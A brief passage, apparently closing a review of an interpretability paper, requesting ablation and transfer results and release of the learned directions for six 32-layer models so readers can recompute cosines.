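- ablation and transfer results in both orders, including failures, with usage-matched directions and a measure of coherence

The paper should also come with the directions themselves, so that readers can recompute the cosines and coordinate contributions. For six models with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, the directions take up about three megabytes.
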